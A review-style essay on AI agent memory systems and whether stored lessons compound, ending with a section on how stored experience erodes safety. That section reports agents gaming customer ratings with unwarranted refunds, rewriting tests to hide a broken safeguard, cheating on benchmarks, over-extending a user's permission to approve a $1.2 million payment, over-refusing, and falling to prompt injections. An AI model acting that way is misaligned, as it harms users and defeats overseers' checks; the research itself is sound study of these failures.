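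A system can summarise without losing the original. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly condenses its earlier work, so that experience it doesn't use becomes more and more abstract. The software also keeps the original messages, and the agent can go back to them when it needs a detail, though it may fail to do so.

Even a perfectly preserved lesson may have little influence on what an agent does. In a 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons in ReasoningBank with meaningless symbols, and the agent's success rate on web tasks hardly changed. Removing the lessons did lower it, so having some text there apparently helped even when the text meant nothing. By contrast, agents in other systems that stored raw trajectories did far worse on most tasks when the researchers replaced those trajectories with irrelevant ones.

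Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to lessons that are too vague to guide behaviour. The GitLab lesson is much more specific because it identifies a particular misleading link. The difference between a trajectory and a short rule also resembles Tomasello's distinction between imitation and emulation. A trajectory shows the method used in an earlier attempt, while a short rule often gives only the aim, so the agent has to find its own method.

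The third criterion is that the new behaviour improves performance. People can improve a skill by copying whoever does it best, but an agent's software usually selects lessons without measuring how much they help. ReasoningBank's search would rank a bad lesson from a similar task above a good lesson from a less similar one. ExpeL's votes are closer to selection by merit, although they still depend on how the model rates each rule.

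In an earlier version of Hippo, a bad lesson made the agent fail related tasks. A GitLab task asked which projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The part of the system that wrote lessons had access to this answer, and it wrote a lesson to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent loaded the lesson for three related tasks and failed all 24 attempts by returning "N/A" when the correct answers were the names of projects. The researchers then hid the answer from the part that wrote lessons and excluded lucky successes from the comparison. The new lesson was to sort the user's projects by stars and check the numbers, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts.

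Accurate copying made the bad lesson more harmful because it reached every attempt intact. An agent meets the third criterion only if it does better with its lessons than without them. In a long experiment by Song and colleagues, agents using Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank eventually did worse than agents with no memory.

The update rule includes repetition, the fourth criterion, because each task starts with the store left by the previous one. Later lessons also sometimes depend on earlier ones. On a map website, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory first learned a workflow for finding a place by its name. When a later task asked for a place's zip code, the agent reused the first steps of that workflow, added new ones, and saved the result as a longer workflow. This resembles one of the further features Mesoudi and Thornton find in human culture, the dependence of later innovations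 on earlier ones.

Such progress may be limited. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* distinguishes improving a technique while relying on the same natural phenomena from learning to use new ones, and attributes the diversity of human culture to the second process. An agent on a fixed website can find better routes through the menus, but it will probably run out of improvements, as the homing pigeons did. Voyager has more room to improve because it can combine its programs, but Minecraft's designers decided in advance which tools a player can make.

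### Whether notes to oneself are social learning

Mesoudi and Thornton's second criterion requires others to acquire the behaviour through social learning. It isn't obvious that this happens when one session of a model writes a note and a later session of the same model reads it.

One could say that the agent is learning as an individual. The weights are the same in both sessions, and a person who rereads their own diary is still one person. ReasoningBank's instructions describe the lessons in the first person, as items "that I accumulated from past interaction". *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* calls cumulative cultural evolution "inherently a group-level process", and a single model reading its own notes doesn't look much like a group.

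In the homing pigeon experiment, each newcomer apparently contributed something of its own. But a new session of the same model is less likely to find what the previous session missed, because it has the same general knowledge and habits.

On the other hand, a new session has only what its predecessor saved, whereas a person reading an old diary usually recalls some of the events and can fill in what the diary leaves out. The session is much like the participants in building experiments who saw only the finished products of the people before them. If the note omits an important step, the new session has to rediscover it, as an apprentice would after the master's death. Hippo's instructions are closer to this view, since they describe lessons as optional hints from past tasks.

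Whether notes passed between sessions of one model count as social learning depends on whether one treats the weights or the session as the individual. The session is the better choice for studying how knowledge gets lost, because knowledge that nobody writes down disappears when a session ends. The weights matter more for studying where new ideas come from, and in that case the loop of writing and reusing notes looks like one individual practising. I would therefore count notes within one model as transmission, but only as a weak form of social learning.

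The case is clearer when a different model reads the notes. If an operator replaces the agent's model with a newer one and keeps the files, the new model learns from another model's notes and may detect mistakes that the old one kept making. Wang, Xie and colleagues did something close to this when they gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, a separate agent program, which then completed some tasks that it had failed without the library. But their version of AutoGPT also ran on GPT-4, so the programs in the library had passed to different software running the same model.

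## Whether stored experience compounds into capability

Lessons compound when an agent's earlier ones make later ones easier to gain or more valuable. Suppose an agent completes 50 tasks out of 100 with no notes, 55 with lesson A and 53 with lesson B. If it completes 58 with both, the lessons only add up. If it completes 65, each lesson makes the other more valuable. It might also complete only 56, perhaps because both lessons prevent some of the same mistakes. A simple formula separates the three cases:

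$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0$$

Here $S_0$ is the number of tasks the agent completes without notes, and the other terms are the numbers it completes with A, with B and with both. The interaction $I$ is zero when the lessons' effects are additive, positive when they compound (7 in the example) and negative when they overlap (−2).

Compounding can also speed up learning. An agent that finds ten useful lessons every month has 120 after a year. If each month's lessons help it find 10% more the next month, it has about 214. After three months the totals are only 30 and 33, so a short experiment could easily miss the difference. It may also not show up in success rates, since an agent that already completes 95 out of 100 tasks has little room to improve.

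A claim that an agent's experience compounds should pass three tests:

- The gains continue as the memory store grows.
- Later gains depend on earlier lessons, so an agent without the early lessons would also get less from the later ones.
- The agent beats a memoryless agent that uses the same amount of computing.

Only the test for dependence on earlier lessons distinguishes compounding from mere accumulation. The other two rule out simpler explanations, such as a few useful early notes or a larger computing budget.

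### Memory or extra computing

Song and colleagues tested Hippo, the system that makes eight attempts at each task before writing a lesson, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On WebArena, the average success rate rose from 64.2% without memory to 72.9% with Hippo. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank scored 64.0% and 64.4%, about the same as no memory. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, Hippo raised the success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%. Three weaker models gained between 7 and 9 percentage points on each benchmark. The SWE-bench result is cleaner than the WebArena one because Hippo's judge had access to neither the correct solution nor the official result.

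Song and colleagues also raise the rival explanation that trying a task eight times helps even if the agent learns nothing. Averaged over four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8% on the same sites.

Hippo's figure is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, while the 73.6% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the eight attempts was right. A programmer with good tests often can, but someone who asks an agent how much they spent on food last March would get several different totals and might not know which to believe.

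Retries also have a limit, since the agent failed all eight attempts on more than a quarter of the tasks. That would almost never happen if each attempt had an independent 64.3% chance of success, so the agent presumably kept making the same mistake. A lesson can help in such cases, as it did with the GitLab projects. The fairest comparison would count the tasks solved at least once in eight attempts with Hippo and in eight without.

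Hippo adds little to the cost of eight attempts. On WebArena, they cost an average of \$1.93 per task without memory and \$2.17 with Hippo, including the judging and the writing of lessons. Song and colleagues also let the memoryless agent take up to 50 steps per attempt instead of 30, but its success rate rose only to 65.1%, which did not close the gap.

Other memory systems look much worse on this test. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain agent with Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and Agent Skill Induction, which saves routines as Python functions. The agents with memory could take ten steps per task, while the plain agent could take fifteen because it used no tokens on memory. The plain agent's software also removed duplicated text from web pages. The token budgets matched only approximately,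 since no one can know in advance how many tokens a task will need.

Memory apparently did not improve the agents' success rates on four WebArena sites. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent, without memory, completed 44.8% of tasks, compared with 41.0% for the best memory system. It also used fewer tokens, about 74,000 per task, compared with 83,000 to 107,000 for the others. The plain agent also had the highest success rate with GPT-5.4-mini (32.7% against 29.0%) and Qwen 3.6-27B (42.1% against 40.2%). Even when limited to ten steps and given untrimmed pages, the plain Gemini agent averaged about 41%.

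Memory adds to an agent's computation because the agent uses tokens to write and retrieve lessons, which then lengthen the text that the model has to process at every step. An agent that works on the same website for a year could write a lesson once and use it hundreds of times, but it would have to process the lesson each time.

Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are mostly self-contained, so an agent seldom needs information from earlier ones. Agents with memory could do better on tasks that do need it. On a set of office tasks, the plain agent and ReasoningBank tied at 55.6%.

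Chance also has a large effect in such experiments. The plain Gemini agent completed 54% of the shopping tasks at least once in three runs, but only 42% in all three, so a single run can easily make the worse system look better. Song and colleagues also ran each system three times, and on most WebArena sites Hippo's gain with GPT-5.6 Sol was several times larger than the variation between runs.

Hippo passes the computing test for an operator who would make several attempts anyway and wants more of them to succeed. For an operator who needs only one success and can recognise it, it is unclear from the evidence whether Hippo beats plain retries. The three systems that Hajimiri and colleagues tested did not pass the test.

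### Gains that rise and fall

An agent's average score on a benchmark can hide early improvement followed by decline. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) followed several memory systems through sequences of programming and engineering questions. Most scored higher on average than the same model without memory, but few improved steadily. Many either started strong and then declined, or dropped quickly and levelled off.

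Song and colleagues looked for this pattern in a sequence of 450 coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. At intervals they paused the learning and tested each agent on the first 50 tasks in the sequence, to see whether it had kept what it learned early on, and on a fixed set of 50 tasks it had never seen. Testing didn't change the memory store.

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both helped at first, but their success rates then fell below those of the agent without memory, sooner on the unseen tasks than on the early ones. After 400 tasks, Hippo succeeded on 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. The better of the other two systems reached 62% and 60%. Hippo's store had 83 entries by then, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank.

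Hippo's lead is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a single sequence, and each test set is so small that one task can change the result by two points. Song and colleagues describe Hippo's advantage over the memoryless agent as sustained, which is a weaker claim than that it kept growing.

Giving a capable model more control over its notes doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), four models managed their own memory through a coding agent called OpenCode, inspecting and revising their notes as they liked, with the largest reasoning budget available. All four rose above their starting accuracy and then declined. After 400 steps, GLM 5.2 was back to its starting accuracy, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was doing worse than it had with no memory. The same paper tested seven published memory systems, and each declined in at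 least one setting.

Some long runs are more encouraging. Zeng and colleagues tested Hippocam on two sequences of 300 tasks, one of medical diagnoses and the other of choosing the right software tool. The agents learned the correct answer after every task. On the diagnoses, the cumulative accuracy of Hippocam and two other memory systems, Letta and A-Mem, kept rising in the second half. On tool choice, Hippocam improved only slightly and A-Mem hardly at all. In each sequence, only the three systems leading after 150 tasks continued, so the second-half results leave out the weaker ones.

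*MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores its lessons with the results of checks. It performed much like the alternatives early in a sequence, when there was little to reuse, but later it completed more tasks in fewer steps. ReasoningBank also saved some steps late in the sequence, although it declined in Song and colleagues' experiment. The tasks were different, and ReasoningBank may do better where a website's pages and menus keep reappearing than where each task involves a new software bug.

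A few systems pass the growth test, at least over a few hundred tasks and sometimes when given the correct answers to learn from, but many others fail it. A busy agent could get through 400 tasks in a few weeks, and these experiments don't show what happens after several thousand.

### How a growing store does harm

Song and colleagues tried several ways of updating Hippo's memory on WebArena. The agent succeeded in 64.2% of attempts without memory, but only 61.3% when the model summarised each attempt separately and the software kept every summary. When the model compared the eight attempts before writing a lesson, and the software still kept everything, success rose to 70.1%. Deleting old lessons when new ones replaced them raised it to 72.9%. When the model could also rewrite and merge old entries, success fell to 54.6%.

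When a memory store only grows, outdated lessons stay in it and each new entry competes with the old ones for a place in the context window. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives an example from Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles. One agent had stored a rule for every puzzle, but its software loaded only six entries at a time. The software loaded the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was in the store.

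These problems probably get worse with time. On WebArena, the version of Hippo that kept everything scored only 2.8 points below the full version. After 400 tasks in the coding sequence, it scored 14 points lower on the early tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones.

Rewriting does more damage, probably because it can spoil correct lessons. Like repeated summarising, it may drop a condition or turn a specific warning into vague advice. Hippo avoids much of this by never rewording the entries it keeps.

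Stronger models may be better at deciding what to keep. Lorica describes an experiment by Anthropic in which a newer model made far more progress with 10 memory files than an older model did with 413. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested rather than information it could already see. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex built a small library of skills and used them often, while the older GPT-4o built a larger library of narrow skills and used them less.

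An agent can also copy its own errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that looked up similar past tasks and used the stored answers as examples. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, even when the stored answer was wrong.

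The researchers ran each agent, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini, under four rules for adding to its memory:

| What the agent adds to its starting examples | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an automatic check approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

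The agent did worse when it stored every attempt than when it stored none. With the strictest rule for what to store, its performance kept improving over the run, but that rule required the correct answers, which an agent at work usually doesn't have. The automatic check helped a lot with health records, but on the driving task the agent did worse with it than with a fixed memory.

Mistakes can compound even when useful lessons don't, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent answers wrongly 20% of the time after seeing a correct example and 80% of the time after seeing a wrong one. It starts with only correct examples, and in each later round uses its answers from the round before as examples. In the first round 20% of its answers are wrong, in the second 32% and in the third 39%. The share of wrong answers eventually approaches 50%. If a perfect check removed the wrong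 answers after every round, the share would stay at 20%.

A correct lesson can become harmful when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents that had learned to use an earlier version of a tool. With the new version, they succeeded in 46% of tasks after one earlier task of the same kind, and in 26% after ten. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded in 97% to 100%, however much of it they had. The more often an agent had used a tool, the more it relied on the old usage. The earlier tasks were still in the conversation, but when the agents wrote memory files, most of those files also recorded the outdated usage.

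New lessons can also interfere with old ones that are still correct. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call this "capability erosion", defined as a rise in an agent's expected error on old tasks after it adapts to new ones. They had two small models build up notes on three areas of mathematics and then continue with geometry. Adding the geometry notes lowered average accuracy on the earlier areas from 83.9% to 81.6%, although the models' weights hadn't changed. When the software protected notes that had repeatedly led to success, accuracy fell only to 83.3%. The 2.3-point drop is small, and the models had studied only 30 problems in each area.

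### Whether agents follow what they store

In Xiong and colleagues' study, agents copied from full records of past tasks. Short lessons seem to influence agents less, as Zhao and colleagues found when they replaced stored text with irrelevant trajectories or meaningless symbols. ExpeL, which uses both whole trajectories and written rules, shows this contrast within a single system. Its success on most tasks depended heavily on the trajectories, but corrupting the rules usually made little difference.

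ReasoningBank has no trajectories to distract the agent from its lessons, but the content of those lessons mattered little there too. The researchers repeated parts of the study with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and got similar results.

The researchers suggest two causes besides the vagueness of many lessons. One is that models pay more attention to the latest steps of the current task than to stored advice, according to a measurement of how strongly each part of the text affects the output. The other is that some tasks don't need experience because the model already knows enough. On two sets of factual questions, for instance, even removing the trajectories changed the score by no more than five points, and raised it on one set.

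If symbols work as well as the lessons, the agent isn't benefiting from the content of the lessons, so later lessons can't compound by building on it. The gain might come from the agent taking more care when it is given a block of advice.

In other cases the content clearly matters. Hippo's lesson about shipping costs led the agent to the correct total for home decoration, which a row of symbols could hardly have done. Lessons can also make behaviour worse. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent reliably completed without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed something in its memory, most often a wrong lesson.

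The same paper describes WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the record of the task it came from, so that the agent can check and correct the lesson. An agent using WikiTrace scored an average of 10.7 points higher than one without memory, and 3.2 points higher than one with the same lessons but no links. The links preserve the detail that summarising removes, which may be why they help.

Agents probably follow lessons that are specific and seem to fit the task, and largely ignore vague ones. A store with hundreds of entries may therefore contain only a few that affect what the agent does, for better or worse. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' test on Hippo, with its lessons replaced by symbols, would show how much of Hippo's gain comes from the content of the lessons.

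### Whether later gains depend on earlier ones

Hippo's results suggest one way lessons could compound. Song and colleagues grouped its WebArena lessons by how often the agent had succeeded on the task that produced them. Lessons from tasks on which all eight attempts had failed raised success on later tasks by an average of 3.3 points. The gain was 13.0 points when a minority of the attempts had succeeded and 23.0 when a majority had. An even split produced the largest gain, 55.8 points, but only 24 tasks used such lessons.

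Hippo learns by comparing successes with failures, so it needs some of each. If an early lesson turned eight failures into seven failures and one success, the model would have something to compare and the next lesson should be better, which would be compounding. But a simpler explanation for the figures is that advice may help most on tasks an agent can sometimes do. Compounding would also slow down eventually, because Hippo writes nothing when all eight attempts succeed for good reasons.

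Skills written as programs can build on one another more directly, as when one of Voyager's programs calls another, but they don't necessarily compound. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, points out that the effect of a library is not the sum of the effects of its individual skills. Researchers who test skills one at a time therefore can't tell whether the skills compound or interfere with one another.

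*WikiSkill* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Its agents develop skills over several rounds, and between rounds the system organises what they have learned into a lasting collection of notes. These notes were critical to the gains, which suggests that later skills depended on knowledge from earlier rounds. However, most of the benefit may have come from having well-organised notes rather than from early discoveries leading to later ones.

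The dependence is easiest to see within a single long task. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enters machine-learning competitions. It writes a program, runs it, and derives the next program from an earlier one. If a line of programs stops improving, the system can borrow ideas from the best programs in other lines or combine several of them. With a 12-hour limit, half the usual time, it earned medals in 65.3% of competitions on average.

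Each improved program in MLEvolve depends on its ancestors, much as the steel hammer depends on the stone one. But every improvement is to the same score in the same competition, and as with the homing pigeons, each may leave less room for the next. For experience to compound across tasks, what the system learned in one competition would have to help it learn faster in the next.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to testing this. More than fifty specialists designed five-level sequences of professional assignments in which later levels build on experience from earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of model and software, feedback and revision raised completion by a median of 5.3 points. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the sequences. Current agents evidently have difficulty carrying experience through a long piece of work, although the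 later levels may also be harder in themselves.

*PATH-Bench* (2026) varies the agent's history instead. It measures how much experience of one task helps or harms performance on another, then tests agents after sequences of mostly helpful or mostly harmful tasks. This can show that earlier tasks affect later performance. Compounding requires such an effect, but the effect alone doesn't establish compounding, because ten helpful lessons might each contribute separately.

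A direct test would be to delete the lessons from an agent's first hundred tasks, then run it for another three hundred alongside an agent that kept them. If early lessons compound, the agent without them should learn less from the later tasks and fall further behind than the missing lessons alone would explain. Song and colleagues' experiments remove parts of Hippo's design, not its early lessons, so they don't test this. Hippo improves performance at a small extra cost, and its advantage lasts for at least 400 tasks, but lessons that add up without compounding could produce the same results.

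## How stored experience changes safety behaviour

An agent's lessons mostly record how to finish tasks. After months of ordinary office work, an agent's memory store might hold dozens of notes on sending files and none about a file it should have refused to send. If someone then asks it to send out stolen customer data, the software will probably load the notes on sending files, because they are the most similar to the request. Each note is harmless, but together they make the model more likely to comply.

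Researchers measure safety behaviour with two rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent takes the unsafe action being tested. Despite the name, many of these tests involve no attacker, only a user who asks for something harmful. The two rates needn't add up to 100%, since an agent can accept a harmful request and then fail to carry it out.

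### Learning from harmless tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., September 2025) reports that a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B became much less likely to refuse harmful requests when given strategies from its own earlier work. The agent spent three rounds on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies in its context to 54.4% with them, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases, so harm rose less than the fall in refusals suggests.

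*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested seven models that had learned only from harmless tasks. In one experiment, agents used Agent Workflow Memory to extract routines from 812 WebArena tasks, then were tested on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks. The attack success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o (2024) and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). In another experiment, agents in a simulated home learned from safe chores and then received dangerous instructions. There the rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

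Claude's result on BrowserART changed by six tasks, which could be chance. But all seven models got worse on all three of the study's benchmarks, and 21 changes in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the notes weaken caution

Annotators working for Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had behaved safely without memory but unsafely with it. Often the agent's stored notes contained a step that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting something in a kitchen. In other cases the notes contained a general routine, such as opening a container and putting an object inside, and the agent followed it without considering what the object was.

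In some of the cases, the agent became more competent rather than less cautious. The notes helped it format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously failed at. This explained 38.9% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated home, but only 5% for GPT-4o on BrowserART. The harm is just as real, but part of the measured decline in safety comes from agents that had looked safe because they made mistakes.

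GPT-4o with ReasoningBank behaved unsafely more often when the software loaded more lessons for each task. In the simulated home, agents that received seven or nine lessons did worse than those that received one or three.

More lessons also make the prompt longer, and long prompts can impair a model regardless of their content. To test for this, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's basic instructions by the same amount. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% before it had any experience, 51% with its ReasoningBank lessons and 38% with the longer instructions. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 17%, 22% and 17%. Prompt length alone therefore explains little of the increase.

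The control is less conclusive about whether the content of the lessons matters. The added text elaborated on the agent's instructions, including any safety requirements, and may have made some agents more careful. In the simulated home, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 26.8% of the time with the longer instructions, below its original 30.1%. Replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols, which hardly changed ReasoningBank's success on web tasks, would show whether the lessons themselves weaken caution or whether any text presented as past experience does.

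Zhao and colleagues tested whether lessons about refusing could make agents more cautious by adding 50 harmful tasks to their work and controlling what the agents stored from those tasks. When GPT-4o stored only records of carrying out harmful tasks, its attack success rate kept rising. Storing refusals, alone or together with those records, prevented most of the rise. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse some of them, a problem known as over-refusal. A harmless request can closely resemble a harmful one, so software that retrieves lessons by similarity may retrieve a refusal for it.

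### Repeating what earned good feedback

Agents can also learn to do whatever earned high ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a list of past actions, the feedback on them and a new request. Some agents followed the feedback against the interests of the person they were supposed to help. A service agent offered refunds that customers hadn't asked for. When a user had been shot, a medical agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

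The researchers wrote memories that made a bad shortcut look successful. With these memories, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases. Without them, none of the seven models tested acted unsafely. This is good evidence that the memories caused the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would acquire such memories by itself.

In a longer experiment, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored its own experience. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The exact timing means little because this was a single run with few test requests. But one stored experience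 may have been enough to cause the change, and a safety check at round 50 would not have predicted it.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues reported results for eleven newer models in 40 cases of the same kind. With memory, GPT-5.2's unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service, from 40% to 100% in sales and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. Gemini 3 Pro reached 100% in customer service and medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields, although it had become less safe with memory on BrowserART. A model that resists one kind of misleading experience may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

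Warning the agent about its memories helps only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the later study, a safety prompt lowered GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. Kimi K2's rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%.

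Whether stored experience makes an agent less safe seems to depend mainly on what the agent stores. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the files that hold their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tested each with 30 prompt injections. The attack success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 23.3% to 13.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. For each of the other two models, one fewer attack succeeded.

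### Tests on newer models

Even irrelevant memories can make an agent less careful. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on two platforms for personal agents in *Remembering More, Risking More* (May 2026). Each agent had a note describing a routine task, such as checking that a service was running, and following the note could expose passwords. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated conversations with developers. The more of this text the memory contained, the more often the agents exposed the passwords, in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 exposed them in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on the other, and no agent pointed out the problem.

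This seems to conflict with the equal-length control, in which extra text did little harm. The subject of the text may explain the difference. Longer instructions keep the agent's attention on its rules, while pages of discussion about configuration files may make passwords look routine and leave the safety instructions a smaller part of the context.

*SEABench* (September 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents after they have updated themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30.0% of the safety tests and Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8%. Across the models, agents that had updated their memories failed 37.1% of the time, often because they had lost information about when or where something applied.

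*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a sensible permission can become dangerous when its conditions are lost. In one example, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. The agent asked for confirmation, and the user told it to go ahead without checking. It then saved a note that the user does not want to confirm actions. In a later session, the agent had to apply the settings for a month-end payment run, which would send about \$1.2 million to an unverified account. It questioned the account in all ten test runs without the note, but applied the settings in all ten with it.

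The researchers explain the error with a simplified model. Let $c_0$ be the situation in which the user gave permission, and suppose that acting without asking is harmful everywhere else. The agent can save either of two notes:

$$m_{\text{full}} = (\text{act}, c_0), \qquad m_{\text{gist}} = (\text{act}, \cdot)$$

The full note limits the permission to the original situation, $c_0$, but the gist drops that limit. An agent that follows the full note exactly never acts harmfully, whereas one that follows the gist acts harmfully whenever a new task $x$ falls outside $c_0$, which has probability $P(x \neq c_0)$. Nothing in the gist is malicious, so a filter for planted instructions would not detect it.

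The table shows how often five models took an unsafe action without asking the user in 100 simulated everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. In an earlier session of minor coding chores, the models had received permission to act without asking. The transcript is the full record of that session, and the note is the model's own summary of it.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
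| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For most of these models, the condensed note made behaviour less safe than the raw record did, as one would expect if the agent leaves out the condition when it summarises. Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent can infer a general permission from a limited one. Notes that a judging model rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes.

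Other results in the study give less reason than the table does to expect that better models will solve the problem. Agents practised repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was right. They then faced correct tests that had detected a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. In 96% of runs with notes from the earlier repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 36% without memory. On a benchmark whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% without memory to 74% with it, a larger increase than in the older Opus 4.7. Fable 5's rate barely changed over all runs, from 18% to 19%, but rose from 22% to 34% among the runs it finished.

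Liang and colleagues chose tasks to which the stored permission or procedure did not apply. Their figures therefore show how badly an agent can misuse a harmless note, but don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Whether the drift can be undone

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, attack success rose early as ReasoningBank added lessons, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level on its own. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, the attack success rate for Qwen3-32B on 657 web tests rose from about 52% to over 55%. The increase is modest, but the researchers conclude that people need to monitor agents and intervene in their memories to prevent "irreversible safety erosion".

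The experiments show persistence, which is different from irreversibility. Let $A(M)$ be an agent's attack success rate with memory store $M$. The researchers observed that

$$A(M_t) > A(M_0)$$

as the agent went on working and adding lessons. For the drift to be irreversible, the rate would have to stay higher after anything an operator could do to the store:

$$A(U(M_t)) > A(M_0) \quad \text{for every available operation } U$$

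Watching an agent that nobody corrects can't establish this. ReasoningBank never deletes a lesson, and these agents kept adding lessons from harmless tasks, so there was little reason to expect them to recover without help.

The stronger claim is false in this set-up. The agents began with an empty store and only their notes changed, so emptying the store gives $U(M_t) = M_0$ and, apart from chance, restores the original attack success rate. The equal-length control nearly demonstrates this, because GPT-4o returned to within one point of its original rate on BrowserART once the lessons were gone. The results for agents without memory in the study by Shao and colleagues also indicate that the cause lies in what the software loads.

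But neither group let an agent drift, restored its earlier store and then measured its safety again. The equal-length control withheld the lessons but also changed the instructions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment with office assistants. Before each test, they reset the agent and rebuilt its memory from the first part of a fixed series of interactions. With most memory designs, a shorter history led to fewer violations. Restoring an earlier store should therefore reduce violations, but the researchers did not test this on an agent that had already drifted.

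Researchers have tested how editing an agent's stored notes affects its capability. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote down what they learned. One discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from its files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. To run a similar test for safety, researchers could erase the note about not asking for confirmation and check whether the agent starts asking again.

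*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows directly how a correctable failure can persist, although it studied agent programs rather than memories. The researchers had models repeatedly revise programs that check whether an action is permitted, and then changed the rules. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it relied on old test scores, even though its archive contained a correct one each time. When the researchers updated the scores, the system chose programs that passed all the original tests, although a few still failed on new combinations of events.

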